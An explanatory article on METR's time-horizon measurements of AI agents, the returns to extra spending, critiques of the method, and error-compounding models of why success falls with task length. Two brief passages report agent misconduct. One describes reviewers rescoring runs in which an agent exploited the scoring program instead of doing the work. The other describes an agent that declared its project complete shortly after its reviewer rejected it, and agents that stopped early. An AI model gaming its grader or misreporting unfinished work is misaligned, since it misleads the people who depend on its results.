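# Language models on long tasks, and whether spending more on them keeps paying

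## The claim and what it says about time and money

Language models are computer programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by running it in a loop, where it uses tools, gets the results and then acts again. Agents now write software, run experiments and prove theorems, and some of these jobs would take a skilled person hours or days. Every turn of the loop costs money, so anyone who gives an agent a long job wants to know whether it can finish, and whether a bigger budget would help if it can't.

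A common sceptical view answers no to both. It runs together three statements:

1. Language models are weak at tasks that take a person more than a few minutes.
2. A model gains from extra time or money, but its gains tail off sooner than a person's would.
3. This will stay so, however much developers spend on better models.

Each of these could be true while the others are false. A model might fail most day-long tasks and still improve with every doubling of its budget. Another might finish week-long tasks but gain nothing from a doubled budget, because it lacks the ability to do whatever it failed to do with the original budget. Both facts could also be true today and stop being true with the next release.

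### Time, tokens and compute

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a study from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. They measured a task's length by its *human completion time*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it, regardless of the agent's speed. For example, a person with the right background needs about nine minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of ongoing measurements, so a "two-hour task" may take an agent well under an hour.

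The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. Kwa and colleagues gave most models a simple scaffold that let them run Python and shell commands and trimmed the record of past work to a length the model could still read. OpenAI's o1 got a slightly different scaffold because it struggled to use tools. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise it without any change to the model.

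Models read and write text in *tokens*, units that are often a little shorter than a word, and sellers usually bill by the token. *Test-time compute* is the computation a finished model uses while working on a task, and people usually count it in tokens too. *Training compute* is the computation used to produce the model.

### Where "a few minutes" came from

The figure comes from the short announcement that accompanied METR's March 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Models at that point almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. The best of them, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could "only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long".

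The fitted curves in the full paper allow a check on both numbers. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 50% success on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. A curve of the kind they used, drawn through those two points, gives roughly 94% at four minutes and 20% at four hours, and falls below 10% only between eight and nine hours. This supports the four-minute figure but makes the four-hour figure a bit low for the best model of the time. The four-hour figure looks more accurate for weaker models, and for the whole range of tasks above four hours, which ran to about 30 hours in this collection.

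The claim depends heavily on the word "reliably". Without it, the claim was already wrong in 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished about half of the hour-long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, gives four minutes as the length of task that a much older model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, finishes half the time.

The limit has since moved to many hours or days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a limit of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

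Sceptics have also shifted their position, and the argument over models' weakness on long tasks is now mostly about which tasks they are weak on, and much less about how long the tasks take. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls current abilities impressive but argues that benchmarks exaggerate them. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times those in Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

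### Many steps or hard thought

A task can take a person a long time because it has many steps or because one of them needs hard thought, and the completion time does not show which.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes many steps but no rare idea. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255, and a simple rule determines each move. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, used the puzzle as evidence against language models. A patient child can learn the game, but Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never.

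METR researcher David Rein describes a task at the other end in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The solver gets a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and must find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Attacks on MD5 have been published, but the solver must know which one applies, understand the algorithm well and adapt the attack to the modification. METR estimates that this takes hours, but Rein thinks it requires expertise more than a long sequence of actions.

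The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a difficult case for any measure based on time. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. So does solving a simple differential equation, for somebody who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, since models already answer questions that hardly any person can and still struggle with errands. METR hopes to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though Rein admitted that this is hard to make precise. If the measure does capture that, a model's record on long tasks is mainly evidence of how well it can keep a piece of work going, and only partly evidence of how hard a problem it can solve.

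Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier failures can understand.

### What returns can look like

Suppose an agent fixes bugs with larger and larger budgets. The numbers below are invented and show the total bugs fixed under four patterns that start from the same total.

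| Budget | Proportional | Logarithmic | Power law | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $200 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| $400 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| $800 | 80 | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| $1,600 | 160 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

With proportional returns, doubling the budget doubles the result. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the budget *adds* the same amount, which is five bugs in this example. Under a power law, the result is *multiplied* by the same factor each time, about 1.41 here, and the formula is 10 × (budget ÷ 100)^0.5. The exponent, 0.5, is the *elasticity*, so 1% more spending raises the result by about 0.5%. A *plateau* is the point beyond which further spending adds almost nothing.

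Every column except the proportional one shows *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further dollar adds less than the one before, though it may still add something. On the logarithmic curve, the first extra $100 buys five bug fixes at $20 each, and the last extra $800 buys five more at $160 each. A company that loses $500 to every bug still gains from spending that last $800, but one that values a fix at $50 should have stopped at $400. On the plateau, the last $800 buys no fixes, so it is wasted however much a company values them.

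Comparing agents with people requires a second curve. Suppose the agent follows the power law in the table, and a person fixes only five bugs for the first $100 but has an elasticity of 0.8. Both have diminishing returns. The agent stays ahead until the budget reaches about $1,000, after which the person leads by a growing margin. So agents could win every low-budget comparison and the sceptic could still be right about how the gains compare, which tests at a single budget cannot settle.

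Measurements show more than one of these shapes. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that could be used to train other models. Longer sessions with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost 3.4 times as much as shorter ones and produced about three times as many usable tasks. The cost per usable task was $11.88 in one setting and $12.62 in the other. Output grew almost in proportion to spending, but that is easier when the product is a set of separate items, like the thousand maths problems.

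*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents on improving another model's scores. One version used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the baseline. The extra tokens helped on school arithmetic and short programming exercises, mostly early on, but the gains levelled off on harder material. The agents used the extra tokens to polish the strategy they had started with, which led to "more refinement, not better decisions". If that pattern is general, spending more money helps agents carry out a strategy more than it helps them choose one.

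The claim may not hold generally. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests with token budgets ten to a thousand times the published defaults. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line work) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), but rose less on other benchmarks. An earlier comparison, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), found that training models to use more test-time compute helped on every task studied, though the gains diminished as the tasks grew more complex. Some flattening comes from how performance is measured. A percentage score must level off as it approaches 100, whereas a count of bugs has no fixed maximum.

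*Infrathon* (2026) tests whether agents stop improving during long runs. The agents had to speed up the software that AI systems run on. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it compared one long run on each of six tasks with the best of two or four shorter independent runs that together used the same number of processor hours. An agent that had stopped improving by the end of a short run would do better with several fresh starts. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons. All three exceptions came from Claude, two of them on the tasks with the smallest pieces of code. So Astra, at least, was still making useful progress in the later hours.

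A flat curve can also mean that the agent didn't spend its budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that worked on research projects and could check their remaining tokens, computing and time at any point. Both finished with more than half of their token budget left. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A human researcher might have used all the remaining time. On another benchmark, testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. In such cases, plotting results against the budget *offered* will produce a plateau, but it will reveal little about what the agent would have achieved by using the full budget.

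### Money for tokens and money for models

All the curves so far hold the model fixed and vary the resources it may use on a task. The user pays for those resources on each attempt. The developer pays to build a better model once, before the task exists, and spreads the cost over everyone who uses it. These two kinds of spending can partly substitute for each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which smaller models with well-allocated test-time compute beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems, but adds that such gains depend on the task and on the method of search or checking.

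A better model can also achieve more with the same number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that newer generations usually score higher at large budgets, where they begin to solve harder tasks. In the invented table, a successor might plateau at 35 bugs instead of 20, but spending another $800 on the old model would still gain nothing. The sceptic's second statement, that gains tail off, is about spending more on one model, while the forecast that nothing will change is about whether better models will keep arriving and at what price.

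METR's 2025 study hardly tested whether spending more on running a model keeps improving its results. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a well-paid engineer would have cost for the same task, and Kwa and colleagues left heavier use of test-time compute to future work. The study provided much more evidence about progress over time, and that evidence went against the sceptics. The task length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. However, this trend measures progress per month, not per dollar. Training compute for leading models was doubling every six to ten months over much the same period, so task length grew at roughly the same rate as the compute used to train each new model.

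## Measuring task length in human time

The estimate of a seven-month doubling time comes from four steps: choosing tasks, timing people on them, running agents on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the results. Choices made at each step affect the estimate, and most disputes about the trend concern one of these choices.

### Tasks, people and agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's study, uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps from a programmer's day and take between one and 30 seconds. In one, the solver picks which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Another 97, nearly all from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

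In one 56-minute task, the solver works out from example files the rules that turn one data format into another, then writes a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors. A program scores every result.

METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts, which gives one very slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.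 The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

To test agents, METR first tries out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It now makes six independent runs per task, or about a thousand per model, and limits the tokens and time for each run. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. Each run is finally marked as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a graded score, the agent passes if it reaches a human standard, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

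### From passes and failures to a horizon

The last step turns these results into one number per model. Kwa and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped *logistic* curve as the logarithm of human time rises:

*p* = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's human completion time, and *h* and β are fitted separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply *p* falls with each doubling of *t*. The fitted values are the ones that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that 20 variants of one exercise don't count as 20 separate tests.

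Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at each of five lengths. The data are invented.

| Human time | 2 min | 8 min | 32 min | 2 h 8 min | 8 h 32 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Success rate | 95% | 85% | 65% | 35% | 15% |
| Rate on the fitted curve | 95% | 85% | 64% | 36% | 15% |

The best fit has *h* = 64 minutes and β ≈ 0.59. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. No task in the table takes 64 minutes, which is halfway (on a logarithmic scale) between the 32-minute tasks and those of about two hours. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.59), or about 0.55.

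An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so for the 80% horizon the part inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.59 gives 2.36, so the 80% horizon is 2.36 doublings shorter than 64 minutes, or a little over 12 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β and is about five here. This is typical of the early record, in which Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

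The ratio had risen to nearly 14 by February 2026, when METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 and a half hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. A reader who cares about reliability is therefore better off using the 80% figure directly than dividing the 50% figure by five.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success rates on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether the agent succeeds therefore depends in large part on which task it gets, and a second attempt at the same task often ends like the first. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could determine the result.

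### The record from seconds to days

Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By 2025 the best models had horizons of a few hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a revised collection of 228 tasks and different testing software. Comparing the two sets of estimates shows how much they depend on the tasks.

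| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Confidence interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | 58 to 170 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
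| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

The later GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR has published horizons of 78, 94, 110 and 121 minutes for o3 at various times, depending on the tasks and the test software, so the estimates are not precise to the minute.

The estimated growth rate also changed. METR calculates it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled about as fast, every 204 days. On the revised tasks, METR still found a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period, using the old estimates for models from before 2023. But the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and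 from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, one every 131 days by about seven, and one every 89 days by about 17. METR attributed the change to lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. It thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it called a natural consequence of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them. The case for faster growth since 2024 is reasonable, but it depends on few models and on the choice of tasks.

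Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR first estimated its horizon at 14 and a half hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 after correcting a mistake in the fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less, because the results depend more on modelling choices as models approach the limit of the task collection.

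The same problem explains the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour figure. A stronger agent might have 20, 20, 19, 17 and 13 successes on the invented tasks. Its fitted 50% horizon would be about 15 hours, but the longest task takes only eight and a half, so the estimate comes from extending the curve past the data. If three more of the agent's hundred runs succeeded, all on the longest tasks, the horizon would rise to about 43 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection.

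### The November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results that use them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work that calls for judgment, on which models did worse.

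Faisal, the source for GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week, also reports, citing The Information, that task length has been doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), or increasing tenfold in a year. This is much faster than the original study's seven months and somewhat slower than the 89 days METR had calculated for models since 2024. The three figures cover different periods and tasks, so they can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the original headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

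As a rough check, doubling the February figure of 12 hours every 3.6 months gives about 68 hours by November, and doubling it every seven months gives about 29. A 40-hour working week lies between them. But the February figure could have been anywhere from five to 66 hours, so a week in November is compatible with either rate.

In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for task length at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called that far too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, adding that METR might be unable to build tasks to measure it. The reported week is well above the January median but well below the March guess.

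### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

The formula assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

They estimated how hard each task was for the models from the models' passes and failures, using item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, where METR's formula uses a straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for the models than one that takes three.

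As a result, going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold steps. The flexible curve also better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, by all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For single models, the gain was usually too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them.

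If there were a barrier at "a few minutes", tasks of that length should suddenly become much harder for models, and large gains in ability should move the horizon very little. The opposite seems true in this range. A model that has just become good enough for three-minute tasks is almost good enough for 25-minute ones, so a small further gain should be enough to reach them. The sceptic's figure was accurate about where reliable performance ended in early 2025, but models were about to pass that range with little further improvement. By the same reasoning, a rise in a model's horizon from four minutes to 15 is little cause for optimism. Nguyen and Fithian found that models with those two horizons differ very little in their chance of success at *any* task length.

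A drop in success around one minute may be partly due to a change in the kind of task, rather than its length. Kwa and colleagues noticed the drop between tasks under a minute and those over a minute, which is where one collection ends and another begins. The short tasks are single steps, and some are multiple choice, while the longer ones require an agent to work in a computer environment.

The overall trend holds up well despite this criticism. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without reference to minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch, so its chart is a good record of rising ability even where the figures in minutes are inaccurate. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves give nearly the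 same horizons. Nobody can infer the shape of the curve past about 30 hours from those data, because the tasks stopped there. Another flat stretch beyond that point would make month-long horizons arrive suddenly, while a steep stretch would delay them.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, takes the objection further. On a thermometer, one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has that property, so statements such as "capability is growing exponentially" or "progress has hit a wall" have no firm meaning. That seems right about capability in the abstract, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that the human length of the METR tasks models can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that finding either. METR uses release dates only to plot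 the horizons, not to estimate them, so its method doesn't force them onto an exponential. METR also reports that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

### Errors in the human times

The horizontal axis of each of these curves is human time. METR treats each task's time as exact, though it may be based on three or four attempts by people who differ a lot in speed, or on an expert's guess. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the 228 tasks used an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement. METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

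ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how this uncertainty affects the horizons and their growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's workers were systematically faster or slower than typical people by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

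If every human time is off by the same factor, every model's horizon is off by that factor too. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon because tasks that happen to be easy or hard for models shift all the horizons together. Because of errors in the human times alone, a horizon estimated at one working week could be anything from about two working days to more than two weeks, but the doubling time would hardly change.

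METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths, which biases those lengths, and therefore the models' horizons, downward. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours, but a mean of successful times leaves that out. METR's usual figures also don't show that skilled people failed in about half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (272 of 558). ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

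An error that grows or shrinks with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests one that the public data can't rule out, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. The measured times for long tasks would then be shorter than an average professional would need, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

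Kwa and colleagues have already reported a possible tilt in the other direction. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public software projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. They suspected that the difference came from the benchmark's time estimates, which assume somebody who already knows the project. If these understate the time an outsider needs, and do so most for easy repairs, then the early models' horizons are too short and the growth looks too steep.

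A task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. When METR tested agents on repairs to its own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of work by someone who knows the code well. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

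### Which tasks, and how long they can get

METR concedes the shortage of long tasks more readily than any other objection. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and concludes that METR "must build and incorporate much longer tasks". The January revision had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which helped lower the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The November collection goes further, but longer tasks make it harder to time people. Timing four people on a week-long task takes about a month of paid skilled work, and more if some of them fail, so estimates will probably continue to replace measurements for the longest tasks.

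Individual results show, even without a fitted curve, that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete some tasks that take people far longer than a few minutes. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably.

The tasks also mostly involve software, which limits conclusions about other work. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed, and that it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has never claimed that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do any eight-hour job.

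Kwa and colleagues rated their longer software tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is only partial evidence that progress extends beyond tidy exercises, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

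Outside software, the time a task takes humans is sometimes a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to extend the method to video understanding, where human time had little relation to success, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still fit a curve and read off a horizon in such cases, but the number has little meaning.

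The gap that Naam reports between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI and Google is the most direct evidence on this question. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that holds up, horizons grow at different rates on benchmark tasks and in daily work, and METR's finding of similar trends on messy and clean tasks would not apply to daily work. However, the benchmark side of Naam's comparison converts scores on Epoch AI's general index into METR-style horizons rather than using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

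Developers also know what METR tests. METR has published the general subjects of its tasks and some examples, so a company could train its models on similar work, which would raise the horizon more than it raised ability elsewhere. METR keeps many of the tasks private and requires the companies that run open models for it to retain no data from the tests. This protects against a model having seen the answers but does little against training on the same kind of problem. Testing models on work from outside the collection is a better safeguard. The check on METR's own repairs did this, since no model could have trained on them. But that set was small, and although agents matched the contractors' times on it, the result doesn't show anything about the trend.

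Longer tasks will not remove every difficulty, because METR counts only work that people can't simply split among themselves, and Cotra observes that longer projects are usually easier to split. In a month of work on an online shop, for example, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory panel. Projects that take years nearly always have to be divided, so perhaps only something like a mathematician's year on a single hard conjecture counts as a year-long task.

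If all large projects split cleanly, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a long project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that their written records don't capture, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't require that understanding could itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. On that scale, a project that splits into a hundred independent parts would be about as long as its longest part, however many person-months it took.

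## Why success falls as a task gets longer

Dividing a project among many agents works only if the parts don't depend on each other. When each step builds on the one before, one mistake can ruin all the later steps, and a longer task has more steps where a mistake can happen. This is the simplest explanation of why success falls with length, and it accounts for much of the observed decline but not all of it.

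### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that mistakes on different steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = *p*^*n*

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

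*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p* ≈ 0.693 / (1 − *p*)

The approximation on the right is good when *p* is close to 1. An agent that gets 99% of steps right reaches the 50% point at 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right reaches it at 693.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
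| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

The task length at which a model succeeds half the time depends on its error rate per step, 1 − *p*, and halving that rate roughly doubles the length. A gain of one percentage point in per-step success therefore adds more steps when the success rate is already high. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that short tests can hide improvement on long tasks. If three successive models score 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% on single steps, the second gain is half the first, and progress seems to be running out. But the tasks they can finish half the time have 69, 138 and 277 steps. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to support a gloomy conclusion in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".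 The formula implies a ceiling on task length if *p* is stuck, but exponential growth if developers can keep halving the error rate. It doesn't include the cost of each halving, so it can't settle whether the spending is worthwhile.

### A failure rate per minute of human work

Steps are hard to count outside puzzles, since an hour of programming might contain 20 steps or 2,000 depending on who is counting. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with human time. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

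P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the task's human completion time and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. How the work is divided no longer matters, so one 60-minute task carries the same risk of failure as six ten-minute pieces of it combined.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

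The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.322. Its 90% horizon would be 73 minutes, its 99% horizon seven minutes, and its 99.9% horizon 42 seconds. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate makes the horizon about ten times shorter. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that agents would need about four years to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow much the same trend as those at 50% and 80%, though it hasn't measured them.

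### Where the constant rate fails

If each agent fails at a constant rate, its 50% horizon should be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. METR's measurements provide a way to check this. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the figures for Opus 4.6 are those METR published before its correction.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured | Measured ratio |
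|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | about 1 h | about 14 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best agent in the data that Ord analysed, and noise could explain the difference between its ratio and the one a constant failure rate predicts. For later agents, the difference is too large for noise to explain. They fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on long ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant rate gives 94% success on 27-minute tasks, while METR's fitted curve gives 80%. On 16-hour tasks, the constant rate gives 10%, while a curve of METR's kind through the same two horizons gives about 33%.

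One possible reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty per minute. Suppose an agent follows the constant-rate formula exactly, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is three hours and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. At 12 hours it still succeeds 30% of the time, almost always on the easier half, whereas a single half-life of three hours would give 6%. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third, which suggests that difficulty varies a lot among tasks of similar length.

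The other possibility is that the risk really does fall as the work goes on, perhaps because an agent that has survived the first part of a task has understood it. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate in February 2026 after a reanalysis of METR's data that let the risk change with time. The new formula has one more parameter:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

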